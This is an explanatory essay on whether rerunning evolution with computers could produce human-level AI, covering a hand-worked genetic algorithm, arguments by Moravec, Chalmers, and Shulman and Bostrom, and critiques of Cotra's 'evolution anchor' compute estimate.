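# What decades of artificial evolution experiments say about evolution-based AI forecasts

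## The argument that computers could repeat what evolution did

Evolutionary computation means running natural selection, or a simplified version of it, on a computer. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly copies candidate solutions with changes and keeps those that do better. Programmers have used such algorithms since the 1950s to solve engineering problems, to study biology with populations that breed in milliseconds, and sometimes in the hope of evolving intelligence without having to design it.

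One argument about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so selection run with enough computing power ought to produce it again. Some forecasters estimate the computation that all animal nervous systems have performed over evolutionary history and use the total, which they call an evolution anchor, as an estimate of the computation needed to produce human-level AI. Part of this reasoning is philosophical, but the rest is a claim about what selection achieves when people run it on computers, which can be checked against decades of experiments.

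### A genetic algorithm worked by hand

Natural selection needs variation (individuals differ), heredity (offspring resemble their parents) and a link between the differences and the number of offspring. None of these requires cells or DNA. A genetic algorithm, the best-known kind of evolutionary algorithm, usually uses strings of digits instead. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, describes two uses for such programs, solving problems and modelling evolving systems, and both matter here.

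A simple example of a genetic algorithm searches for the whole number from 0 to 31 with the largest square, which is obviously 31. Each number is written as five binary digits, worth 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The fitness function, the rule the experimenter uses to score candidates, is the square of the number. David Goldberg's textbook on genetic algorithms starts from four strings chosen by coin toss, and *A Genetic Algorithm By Hand* sets out Goldberg's first round of breeding. The last row of the table shows one more round of the same procedure.

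| Population | Strings | Numbers | Fitness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 01101, 11000, 01000, 10011 | 13, 24, 8, 19 | 169, 576, 64, 361 | 1,170 |
| Generation 1 | 01100, 11001, 11011, 10000 | 12, 25, 27, 16 | 144, 625, 729, 256 | 1,754 |
| Generation 2 | 11011, 11001, 11010, 10001 | 27, 25, 26, 17 | 729, 625, 676, 289 | 2,319 |

Selection works like a weighted roulette wheel. The string 11000 has 49% of the starting fitness, so on average it gets about two of the four places among the parents, while 01000 gets about a fifth of one place. When Goldberg spins the wheel, 11000 gets two places and 01000 gets none. The program then pairs the parents, cuts each pair at a random point and swaps the ends, an operation called crossover or recombination. Cutting 11000 and 10011 after the second digit gives 11011 and 10000. The first, which is 27 in binary, is better than either parent.

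For the second round, suppose the wheel gives close to the expected result: two places for 11011, one each for 11001 and 10000, and none for 01100. Crossing 11011 with 10000 after the fourth digit gives 11010 and 10001. Crossing 11011 with 11001 after the third digit gives back the same two strings. Total fitness rises again, but 01100 was the last string with a 1 in the third place, and it left no offspring. Without that 1, crossover can't produce anything better than 27, however many rounds follow.

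Only mutation, a random flip of a digit, can restart progress. If it flips the third digit of 11011, the result is 11111, or 31, the answer. Goldberg's example assumes one mutation per thousand digits copied. At that rate, a 1 will take about 250 generations, on average, to appear in the third place in a population of four strings. Mutation and crossover are both variation operators, which produce new candidates from old ones. A language model that rewrites code can also serve as one.

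Biologists and programmers both picture this process as a climb across a fitness landscape. Every possible string is a point on a map, its neighbours are the strings one mutation away, and its height is its fitness. The landscape in the example is as easy to climb as possible, because changing any 0 to a 1 always increases the square, so an uphill path leads from everywhere to the single peak. If the fitness function instead gave 11111 a score of one and every other string zero, the map would be flat except for one spike. Selection would have no slope to follow, and the algorithm could only guess. Guessing is practical with five digits, which allow only 32 strings, but not with a thousand, which allow about 10^301. Rugged landscapes fall between these extremes. On them, a population climbs the nearest hill and stays there, although much higher hills exist elsewhere. Nobody knows which kind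 of landscape surrounds the designs for intelligence, and much of the argument about evolution and AI depends on the answer.

### Moravec, Chalmers and the case from nature

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, the roboticist Moravec (1976) argued that if evolution had reached intelligence more than once, people should have "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". Vertebrates and molluscs descend from something like a hydra, with a primitive net of nerves, and both branches produced clever animals. Moravec describes an octopus that probes a corked fishbowl containing a lobster, retreats to its lair, then returns and pulls the cork. Crows and ravens do well at kinds of learning for which they use brain regions that mammals lack. Birds, bats and insects had likewise shown that flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane. The obstacle was a lack of power.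 Moravec estimated that the computers of the day were a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems, and thought electronics could close the gap in a decade.

Two years later, Moravec (1978) stated the inference as a general rule in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, writing that designing the equal of any naturally evolved thing is "not an impossibly difficult task".

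*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a short note filed under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, contains two early objections. The first is a doubt that even a billion times more processing power would be enough with the ideas of the time. The second is that evolution apparently spent most of its two billion years at the lower levels, perhaps on single cells that did not yet reproduce sexually. The second point helps Moravec, because if most of the work went into cells, and engineers do not need cells, they have less to repeat. The first is more damaging, because it concerns what processing power can achieve.

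In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution produced it, then people can produce AI before long, meaning within centuries. The second premise assumes that people should be much quicker than evolution because they have intelligence to work with and evolution did not. Chalmers notes that one could object that evolution had supernatural help, a history too complex to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. To expose some of these objections, Chalmers adds to both premises that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so that anyone who believes in extraordinary luck has to deny the first premise openly.

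Chalmers considers artificial evolution as one of several routes to AI, along with brain emulation, direct programming and machine learning. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, written after critics had responded, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument "a secondary role" behind the argument from brain emulation, citing worries about complexity and luck. Chalmers also wrote that artificial evolution "already has some strong accomplishments within its first few decades", but gave no examples. The claim needs them, because the reply offers no other reason for readers who doubt that selection on computers gets very far to change their minds.

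### Two arguments where there seemed to be one

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments that evolution's success makes AI feasible, each with its own premises. The first is that the problem must be fairly easy, so engineers will solve it somehow. The second is that engineers could simply run evolution again.

According to the argument from problem difficulty, evolution produced human intelligence, so the task was "non-hard" for evolution, so it is not extremely difficult for engineers, who will therefore manage it before too long. The weak step is the one from evolution to engineers. It requires optimism about human ingenuity, and as Shulman and Bostrom point out, that optimism needs support from outside the argument. With enough optimism, the evolutionary premises become unnecessary, because sufficiently clever engineers could solve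 even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

Their argument from evolutionary algorithms needs no cleverness, only quantity. In paraphrase:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not hard for evolutionary processes.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough for genetic algorithms to recreate, on a human timescale, the cumulative optimisation power of the natural selection in our past.
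4. So, before long, genetic algorithms will produce results comparable to some of evolution's, human-level intelligence included.

Experiments can test only the third of these, which we will call the recapitulation premise. Biologists don't dispute the first, and the second concerns how often intelligence arises on planets like the Earth, of which we have a sample of one. But people have been running genetic algorithms for decades, so we can compare the results with the computing power used.

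Shulman and Bostrom themselves doubted that the recapitulation premise could be established. In 2012 they estimated that a straightforward simulation of the relevant evolution would remain out of reach even after another century of Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power. An engineer could avoid many of nature's inefficiencies, which might reduce the computation needed, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say by how much. For all anyone knew, the saving might be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. They left the estimate of this crucial quantity to others.

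### "Evolution did it, so it is not hard"

Premise 2 looks innocent. Evolution managed to produce us, so how hard can it have been?

The problem is that we could not have observed evolution failing to produce intelligence on our own planet. *Observation selection effect*, an encyclopaedia entry on the rationality forum LessWrong, begins with the example of a phone poll. If only wealthy people own phones, the poll will overestimate average wealth, because wealth affects who is sampled. An observation selection effect is the same bias applied to the existence of the observer, since only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to ask how likely that was. Suppose that just one life-bearing planet in 10^1000 ever produces human-level intelligence, and that the universe is big enough for it to happen somewhere. The inhabitants of that planet will find that evolution succeeded, just as they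 would if it succeeded everywhere.

Shulman's lecture slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, use sonar to illustrate the asymmetry. If sonar, which bats and dolphins have, were extremely hard to evolve, we should not expect to find it on our planet, so finding it is decent evidence that it wasn't that hard. The same inference fails for intelligence, because intelligent creatures will find intelligence on their planet however hard it was to evolve.

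The support for premise 2 depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), one should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. There would be vastly more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so SIA supports premise 2 almost regardless of the fossil record. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that a believer in SIA should still bet heavily on easy evolution even if the other evidence ran a trillion trillion to one against it. Many people will find that too strong a conclusion to draw from our own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), one should instead reason as a random member of some class of observers. If that class is "evolved intelligent beings", the fact that we evolved is no evidence either way, which leaves the question of what the evolutionary record adds.

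We were bound to find intelligence in our own line of descent, but not in others, so Moravec's evidence from zoology stands up to the objection when it is used to show that intelligence also evolved elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely simple nervous system, yet octopuses have memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants reached comparable abilities along separate lines. Getting from the first simple nervous systems to a crow's or an octopus's brain was therefore probably not a rare accident. But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and the evolution of neurons may itself have been the unlikely step. Nor does the intelligence of crows prove that a crow's brain could be scaled up to a human's.

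The timing of human evolution is a second clue to how many improbable steps it required. A step is "hard" if it would usually take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in sequence within a time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*. So among planets that complete all the steps while habitable, the share that finish in the first four-fifths of the habitable period is 0.8^*n*. Earth is roughly at that point, with 1.1 billion of some 5.5 billion years left. For seven hard steps the share is 21%, a figure that Shulman and Bostrom take from the economist Robin Hanson. For twenty steps it is about 1%. It is therefore unlikely that our history contained dozens of hard steps, and very unlikely that more than one occurred after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

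But 0.8^*n* depends only on the number of hard steps, not on how hard each one was. Hanson illustrates this with burglars who must pick five locks within an hour, when we hear only about those who succeed. In those reports, a lock that takes a million years to pick on average will seem to have taken about as long as one that takes ten hours. Similarly, Earth's timetable would look the same even if one step were absurdly improbable. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that premise 2 gets strong support under SIA and "perhaps moderate support" under SSA. That seems about right, so the objection weakens the evolutionary argument but doesn't defeat it.

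Experiments on computers do not have this problem. If a researcher starts a thousand artificial worlds and 999 come to nothing, the researcher can count all 999 failures, so the success rate can be taken at face value.

Readers of the literature are in a worse position than the researcher because they see a biased selection of runs. People adjust mutation rates and fitness functions over many trial runs, then publish the run that worked, since runs that level off early make dull papers. Reporting every run would fix this selection bias. Until researchers do so routinely, the published record will tend to make artificial evolution look more successful than it is. Good results therefore deserve some discount, and a published plateau deserves more weight.

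Even a spectacular success in an experiment of this kind would not show how much luck the origin of life or of the neuron required, because the experimenter normally supplies the copying mechanism, the code and the world. It would support the recapitulation premise but would not change the case for premise 2.

### Speed, volume and return

"Cumulative optimisation power" could refer to how fast selection runs, how much of it there is, or how much it achieves. These are separate quantities, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

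Speed is the number of generations per unit of time. Computers are already faster than nature for simple candidates. A laptop could run the five-digit example above for thousands of generations in a second, whereas a bacterium needs about twenty minutes to divide even in good conditions. But the program must score every candidate, and a candidate with a brain has to develop, learn and act before the program can score it. Computers would lose their advantage if simulating that life took longer than living it. They would certainly lose it if the candidates were physical robots, in which case Shulman and Bostrom think that repeating the important steps might take millions of years.

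*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) claimed that people were "re-evolving mind (in a fashion)" ten million times faster than nature had the first time. It based this on a comparison of how the memory of large computers grew each decade with how the largest nervous systems grew every hundred million years. Engineers designed those memories, without selection acting on any population. The figure shows that hardware grew quickly, but it is no evidence that running selection on that hardware would achieve anything.

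Volume is the number of births, or the amount of computation, which forecasters count in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). A fast process with a tiny population can still have a small volume, as in the example above, which has only four births per generation. A computer matches nature's volume if its total reaches the total for the organisms that matter, but it is hard to decide which ones do. Counting every microbe that ever lived gives a far larger target than counting only animals with nervous systems, and Shulman and Bostrom prefer to count neurons. Once the target is fixed, reaching it depends mostly on hardware and money, so a shortfall today may disappear later.

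Return is the functional complexity gained per birth or per FLOP. Functional complexity means structure that does a job, as opposed to mere length. The total gained is volume multiplied by average return. If artificial selection gains a tenth as much per birth as nature did, it needs ten times as many births to match nature's total, and if it gains a thousand times as much, it needs only a thousandth as many.

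Artificial evolution might produce intelligence more efficiently than nature did, because an engineer could select for intelligence alone and set a graded series of tests. Much of natural selection drove other changes, such as the continuing adaptation of immune systems and parasites to each other, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. But artificial evolution might also be less efficient, because a programmer must either use computation to simulate a physically realistic world or settle for something simpler, whereas organisms already had a real one to adapt to. Shulman and Bostrom think a purpose-built artificial environment would probably be more efficient than a copy of nature. This is plausible, but they offer no experiments to support it.

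Return need not stay constant either, and this matters more than its value at any one moment. In the five-digit example, the first four births raised the best number from 24 to 27. The next four did not raise it, and with crossover alone, four million more would not have raised it either. A faster computer would have reached the same standstill sooner. If artificial populations generally behave like that, the recapitulation premise fails however much hardware improves, because no volume can make up for a return of zero.

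The premise can be tested by plotting functional complexity against births or computation, over runs long enough to show whether growth slows. Complexity that kept rising, at roughly the rate in natural populations or faster, would count for the premise. Complexity that leveled off while the computer was still running would count against it, more so if the same happened with larger populations and richer worlds. When an experimenter supplies well-made parts, or rewrites the fitness function each time progress stops, some of the gain is due to the experimenter. Natural selection had no such help, and the argument from evolutionary algorithms does not allow for any.

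## How the evolution anchor is calculated and used

An evolution anchor is an estimate of how much computation evolution performed. The best-known one comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report by a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra wanted to know when somebody would be able to afford the computation to train such a system. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so Cotra based several guesses on biology. The lowest starts from the roughly 10^24 FLOP that a human brain performs between birth and age 32. The highest is the evolution anchor, at about 10^41 FLOP.

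### Counting worms

Almost all animals have neurons, so Cotra dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, when animals split from other complex life. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which becomes 10^16 in the calculation. The next figure is the number of animals alive at any moment. Nematodes, a group of tiny worms, number somewhere between 10^20 and 10^22, and Cotra takes 10^21. Finally, each worm's nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s. The laboratory nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so this allows a little over one operation per synapse per second. Then:

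10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra treats the "average ancestor" as a nematode because the number of tiny animals has probably stayed much the same throughout the period. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP every second, nearly as much as all the nematodes, but there were very few people, or none, for almost all of that time. The word "ancestor" is used loosely, since nematodes are our distant cousins and the sum is meant to cover every branch of the animal kingdom.

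Rounding 600 million years down to 10^16 seconds understates the time by a factor of two, which hardly matters when the number of worms is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing the report, Cotra warned that the estimates were "very much in flux". Cotra had thought less about the evolution anchor than about any of the others.

To extend this claim about animals to AI, Cotra assumes that human-designed architectures and optimisation algorithms will be "about as efficient as natural selection", meaning that engineers will get about as much from each FLOP as evolution did. Cotra centres the estimate on 10^41 FLOP, with a spread of about five orders of magnitude that extends further below that figure than above it.

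Cotra had reasons to put the centre lower. The number of worms depends on how many the soil and sea can feed, and a search for intelligence would hardly need so many. Survival in the wild is also a noisy test of ability, and an engineer could design cleaner ones. But the sum leaves things out, such as the evolution of what came before neurons, and for the simplest animals, simulating the DNA might take more compute than simulating the nerves. Cotra treated the two kinds of error as cancelling out and called this "an easy fudge". Cotra did move the lifetime anchor, raising it by three orders of magnitude, partly because human products tend to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. The same shift would have put the evolution anchor at 10^44.

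The evolution anchor's 10% weight is the probability that everything cheaper fails and something like 10^41 FLOP is enough. Cotra thought there was a 90% chance that the computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough with the algorithms of 2020, and an 80% chance that the next most expensive hypothesis, or something cheaper, would be enough. The anchor's weight is the difference between the two. The next most expensive hypothesis involves training a network somewhat larger than a human brain on tasks that take months or years to complete, at about 10^38 FLOP. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

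The estimate also falls over time, because Cotra assumes that better algorithms will halve the requirement every two years, up to a maximum saving of five orders of magnitude. This takes the median from about 10^41 FLOP in 2020 to about 10^36 by 2100. The limit matters more than the pace, since five orders of magnitude is only about 17 halvings, and eighty years of halving without a limit would cut the requirement by a factor of a trillion. The forecast therefore starts by assuming that engineers get as much from each FLOP as nature did, and by 2100 it assumes that they get 100,000 times as much.

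### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom did a similar calculation in 2012, but they counted neurons and asked how fast a computer would have to be to simulate the whole history of evolution in one year. They started with 10^19 insects and assumed that each had 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly. They then multiplied by ten to account for birds, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. They assumed a billion years of evolution, so the computer would have to simulate these neurons a billion times faster than real time.

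The remaining quantity is the compute needed to simulate one neuron, which depends on how much detail the simulation includes. The Hodgkin–Huxley model in the table below reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, and multicompartmental models also divide each cell into parts. The third column shows the compute per neuron multiplied by 10^25 neurons and by a billion, and the fourth shows the total over the year.

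| Type of simulation | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract models of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | 1,200,000 | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartmental neurons | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end agrees with the table, but the lower end seems to be a mistake. With their inputs, the least demanding simulation needs about 10^34 FLOP/s, a thousand times more than they say. To get 10^31, simulating each neuron would have to take a thousandth of an operation per second. They may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude for abstract models twice, which would give exactly 10^31, but they don't show their working.

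Correcting the slip strengthens the paper's conclusion. The fastest supercomputer it cites ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that pace, 10^31 FLOP/s was a century away, so the claim that a century of Moore's law would not be enough was only just true at the bottom of the range. Reaching the corrected figure of 10^34 would take about 120 years.

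Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is a total, so it has to be converted to a speed before it can be compared with this range. Performing it in a year would take about 3 × 10^33 FLOP/s, slightly below the corrected bottom of the range. The two calculations agree at the low end because they assume similar amounts of neural activity. At one FLOP/s per neuron, Shulman and Bostrom's animals perform 10^25 FLOP every second, the same as Cotra's worms, although insects account for most of the first total and nematodes for all of the second. Nearly all the remaining disagreement is about how closely one has to imitate a neuron.

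Even so, volume is the better-understood part. The corrected range spans ten orders of magnitude, while Shulman and Bostrom thought smarter search might save 5, 10 or 25, a spread of twenty. If search saves 25 orders of magnitude and neurons take little compute to simulate, 10^9 FLOP/s is enough, far less than a phone provides. If it saves 5 and neurons take a lot of compute, the requirement is 10^39 FLOP/s, and nobody will ever meet it by building faster chips. We can probably rule out the low extreme, because people have had machines of that speed for decades and have run evolutionary algorithms on many of them. The remaining range is still enormous, and better estimates of the number of insects would do little to narrow it.

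### Who pays for the world?

Both calculations cover brains but leave out their environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objected that working out what a neuron does requires working out what stimulates it. Training AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, requires keeping track of the board as well as the network, and rerunning evolution would likewise require keeping track of the mud, the weather and the other animals.

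How much this adds depends on how realistic the simulated world has to be. Sempere's examples range from the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, to a planet as large as the Earth with a proper atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculated that running Minecraft's hardware for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and that hardware for a global atmospheric simulation would take about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible next to 10^41. But one copy of Minecraft could not hold 10^21 worms, and an atmospheric model does not simulate the soil they would live in.

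The other extreme is to simulate every molecule. The blogger Meandering Moose, in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, argued that a true upper bound has to include the molecular level because DNA is what evolution changes. Ten billion people with 10^28 atoms each contain 10^38 atoms, and multiplying by a million to include other life and the environment gives 10^44. At one FLOP/s per atom, the total over 10^16 seconds is 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that one FLOP/s per atom is almost certainly too little, since atoms interact and the compute needed grows faster than the number of atoms.

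The best reply to Sempere came from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, who asked how good the simulated environment could be without changing the estimate. The worms' neurons use 10^25 FLOP/s. Suppose the environment gets 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s, less than half as much. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square metre gets nearly 10^10 FLOP/s. A plot ten metres by ten gets about 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly what a high-end graphics card provides. That is enough for fairly detailed physics, and a programmer could move computation away from empty plots.

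The argument is weak for worms, as Kokotajlo acknowledged. Shared among 10^21 nematodes, the same compute budget leaves only a few thousand FLOP/s to simulate everything each worm touches. Giving every worm the equivalent of a modest graphics card, at 10^11 FLOP/s, would raise the total to about 10^48 FLOP. Kokotajlo doubted that worms matter much and would have used the compute for larger animals. That may be right, but then simulating the environment takes little compute only because the rerun leaves out most of the animals counted in the original 10^41 FLOP.

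Another participant in the discussion raised a problem with later dates. The forecast has the requirement falling to 10^36 FLOP by 2100 because learning algorithms improve, but better learning algorithms don't reduce the compute needed to simulate the physical environment. Simulating Kokotajlo's world takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for 10^16 seconds, or 4 × 10^40 FLOP in all. That is 40% of the initial requirement of 10^41 FLOP, but 40,000 times the total requirement for 2100. The problem disappears if the improvement comes from smaller populations or a shorter history, since these also shrink the simulated world, but not if it comes from brains that learn faster.

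Cotra also answered the whole objection in a different way, by suggesting that such a world may not be necessary. Text, code and video take almost no computation to supply, and some abstract mathematical environments take little computation but are very rich. Even when a system plays video games, the game uses about as much computation as the player. This is a reasonable bet for AI in general, but it is a weaker defence of the evolution anchor, because nobody has shown that selection in a world that needs little computation can achieve as much as selection in the real one.

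### Selection needs something to search

Jennifer Lin, who reviewed the report in 2022, thought that rerunning evolution would require, besides brains and a world, simulated bodies to connect them and a space of possible designs for selection to search. Lin doubted that anyone could supply that space. In a passage that Ahuja and Schmidt quote, Lin calls evolution's space of architectures much larger than that of 2020's algorithms, "in a way that we don't even know how to specify". Signals in a brain run backwards as well as forwards, its activity changes by more complicated rules than an artificial network's does, and its wiring changes during life.

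Unlike Sempere's objection, this one can't be answered with more computation. Suppose someone has 10^41 FLOP and a perfect simulated Earth, but has chosen a way of encoding animals in which no possible string of code describes a mind. Selection may keep producing better worms, but it will never produce a mind. This is the same problem as the string without a 1 in the third place, except that here mutation can't help either.

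Lin suggested measuring a space that contains brains, then estimating how much compute various search methods would need in it, with a brute-force search through every option as the upper limit. Nobody has done this. DNA read by living cells is one space known to contain general intelligence, but using it requires simulating the cells, which leads to estimates as large as Meandering Moose's 10^60 FLOP. So far, no one has shown how to copy biology in a way that yields a space that certainly contains intelligence and also takes little compute to search.

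Cotra offers a partial reply, which is that ordinary neural networks may be a good enough space to search. Simple versions of gradient descent, a method that calculates which small change to each of a network's parameters would reduce its errors, had already found networks with many useful abilities, including language. This reply has become much stronger since 2020, as such networks have taken on more and more of what people do. But it supports the forecast with evidence from machine learning. The argument from evolutionary algorithms works only if mutation and selection could also find these networks with a feasible amount of computation, which is a separate question.

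### A limit from sunlight

The forecaster Ege Erdil avoided counting animals altogether. Life on Earth runs on a known supply of energy, and physics limits how much computation a given amount of energy can support. Whatever evolution computed, it cannot have exceeded that limit. Ahuja and Schmidt set out the steps:

1. The Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules a year.
2. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which is proportional to temperature. At 3 kelvin, the temperature of deep space, it is about 3 × 10^-23 joules. The year's energy could therefore pay for about 10^47 erasures.
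3. The Earth's surface is nearer 300 kelvin, which takes off two orders of magnitude.
4. A single FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which takes off two or three more.
5. Real physical systems fall short of the limit by four or five orders of magnitude.
6. Most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution, which takes off another two or three.

Erdil arrived at 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. This is the source of the 10^45 figure sometimes given as *the* evolution anchor, though Cotra's own figure is 10^41. The deductions add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude, which gives a range of 10^43 to 10^46, so 10^45 is towards the high end.

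Ahuja and Schmidt thought this far too generous, since no animal computes nearly as efficiently as physics permits. They instead used the efficiency of a human, assuming that a joule used by a person yields more computation than the average joule of sunlight. Their upper bound is about 2 × 10^40 FLOP if efficiency is calculated from the whole body's energy use, and about 6 × 10^40 if it is calculated from the brain's alone. Their best guesses are lower, around 10^37 to 10^38. The revised bounds are just below Cotra's figure and seem to have been reached independently of it.

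The agreement is less impressive than it looks because it depends on a guess about ecology. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on about 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. A billion years of Erdil's energy budget is 4 × 10^33 joules, which would give 2 × 10^47 FLOP at that efficiency. The result falls to 6 × 10^40 only if about one joule in three million goes into computation. That fraction may well be sensible, because very little sunlight ever reaches a neuron, but it affects the result far more than the measured efficiency of brains does.

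A thermodynamic bound limits only the computation that nature performed. As Ahuja and Schmidt note, simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so the bound doesn't answer Sempere. It doesn't answer Lin either, because we can't tell what a search was searching from how much energy it used. Ahuja and Schmidt also doubted whether FLOP are a suitable unit for what evolution did.

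### Three uses of the number

Even if 10^41 FLOP is right, its implications for AI depend on how forecasters use the number, and they have used it in at least three ways.

The anchor can be used as a point estimate, as in Cotra's evolution hypothesis, which says that human-level AI will take about as much computation as evolution did, give or take a few orders of magnitude. This requires engineers' return on computation to be about equal to nature's. If their return is a million times higher or lower, the estimate is too high or too low by the same factor. There is little reason to expect a match, because nobody has shown that the engineers' advantages over nature cancel their disadvantages.

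Cotra gave the evolution anchor only a tenth of the total weight, so errors in its point estimate have a limited effect on the overall forecast. But the economist David Roodman complained in a review, excerpted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, that the report mixes frameworks that contradict one another. Mixing them seems reasonable by itself, since a forecaster can assign probabilities to several hypotheses even if only one can be true. But the weight on the evolution anchor needs its own justification, because evidence for the anchors with lower compute estimates doesn't support this one.

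A more modest use of the anchor is as a soft upper bound: AI will *probably not need more* than 10^41 FLOP. This requires return to be at least as high as nature's, but the bound still holds if AI needs a million times less compute. People who reject artificial evolution can also accept the bound, because it allows for AI built by any method. Cotra's 90% is such a bound, and Karnofsky mostly defends this use in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms of the report but still thought it useful for judging which dates would be surprising.

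The best evidence for the bound is how much machine learning has achieved with relatively little compute. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. On Cotra's figures, that is less than one second of evolution, from which one might expect a very primitive animal at most. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about two seconds of evolution. Machine learning is clearly more compute-efficient than evolution was, at least on these tasks. But these systems were trained by gradient descent, often with human-made data, so the comparison supports a bound on AI without showing that artificial selection would do as well.

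Cotra's other main argument is weaker. Cotra says that even experts have little basis for being confident that a run of 10^41 FLOP would fail, because it would be nearly twenty orders of magnitude larger than anything affordable in 2020. That is a good reason not to put the chance of success near zero, but little reason to put it at 90%, since not knowing what happens at such scales is also a reason to doubt that the run would succeed. Cotra did allow that someone could reasonably put the chance that the bound is too low at 25% instead of 10%.

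Kokotajlo's essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) takes the same approach to smaller numbers. "OOM" is short for order of magnitude, and Kokotajlo asks what the researchers of 2020 could build with a trillion times more computing power. Karnofsky cites the essay in *Forecasting transformative AI* for the intuition that Cotra's larger totals are so enormous that much less computation could easily be enough. Twelve orders of magnitude above AlphaStar's computation is 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the evolution anchor. Kokotajlo imagines several projects, including a rerun of evolution with that much computation. It would start with small brains and enlarge them, but use only a fraction of the computation on the small ones.

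Kokotajlo's project would use about a millionth of the computation in Cotra's total, and a comparison with human brains makes that sound less absurd. Before farming there were fewer than ten million people, and at 10^15 FLOP/s each, all their brains over 300,000 years would have performed at most about 10^35 FLOP. If the important work happened in large brains, an engineer can skip most of Cotra's total, which comes from worms. But a human population starts with everything that earlier selection built, and Kokotajlo's project has to build it again from something small. As a rerun of evolution, the project therefore has to achieve about a million times as much per FLOP as nature did. The essay also describes projects that use other methods, and any one of them would be enough for its argument. Kokotajlo later objected to people who concentrated probability at the evolution anchor and then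 extrapolated Moore's law towards it, because he considered the anchor only a loose upper bound.

Karnofsky uses the evolution anchor more boldly, as a proof that AI is feasible this century. Karnofsky calls the analysis "very conservative" and argues that even if human brains reason in a way no modern AI can match, whatever makes them special should turn up again if one can essentially rerun the history of natural selection. Based on the projections, Karnofsky says, it will be affordable by 2100 to do "as many computations as all animals in history combined". Despite the doubts about environments, Sempere also believed that using as much computation as evolution did would very probably produce something as intelligent as people.

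This requires much more than the soft bound. If the rerun is meant to reassure people who think machine learning will get stuck, machine learning's successes can't be part of the proof. Artificial selection has to match nature's return by itself, all the way to human intelligence. It has to do so in a world that is feasible to simulate and a search space that contains minds, and without unusual luck. Erdil thought that correcting for the selection effect might add as many as six orders of magnitude, or nothing if the abilities that matter evolved within the last ten million years.

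The projections don't reach evolution's amount of computation either. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* reports that Cotra's model doesn't give the evolution anchor a 50% chance of being affordable until around 2090, and that the chance is still near 50% in 2100. A 50% chance means that the largest affordable run is about as big as the median requirement, which Cotra has cut to about 10^36 FLOP by then. That is a hundred-thousandth of the computation animals performed over evolution. The argument that selection is bound to rediscover intelligence relies on repeating what nature did, so applying it to this smaller run requires evidence that artificial selection gets at least 100,000 times as much from each FLOP as natural selection did. Neither Cotra nor Karnofsky provides any. Karnofsky's forecast of about a two-in-three chance of transformative AI by 2100 does not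 depend on a literal rerun of evolution, because he also expects eighty years of better algorithms, more data and more investment.

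## Theory: how fast selection can build complexity

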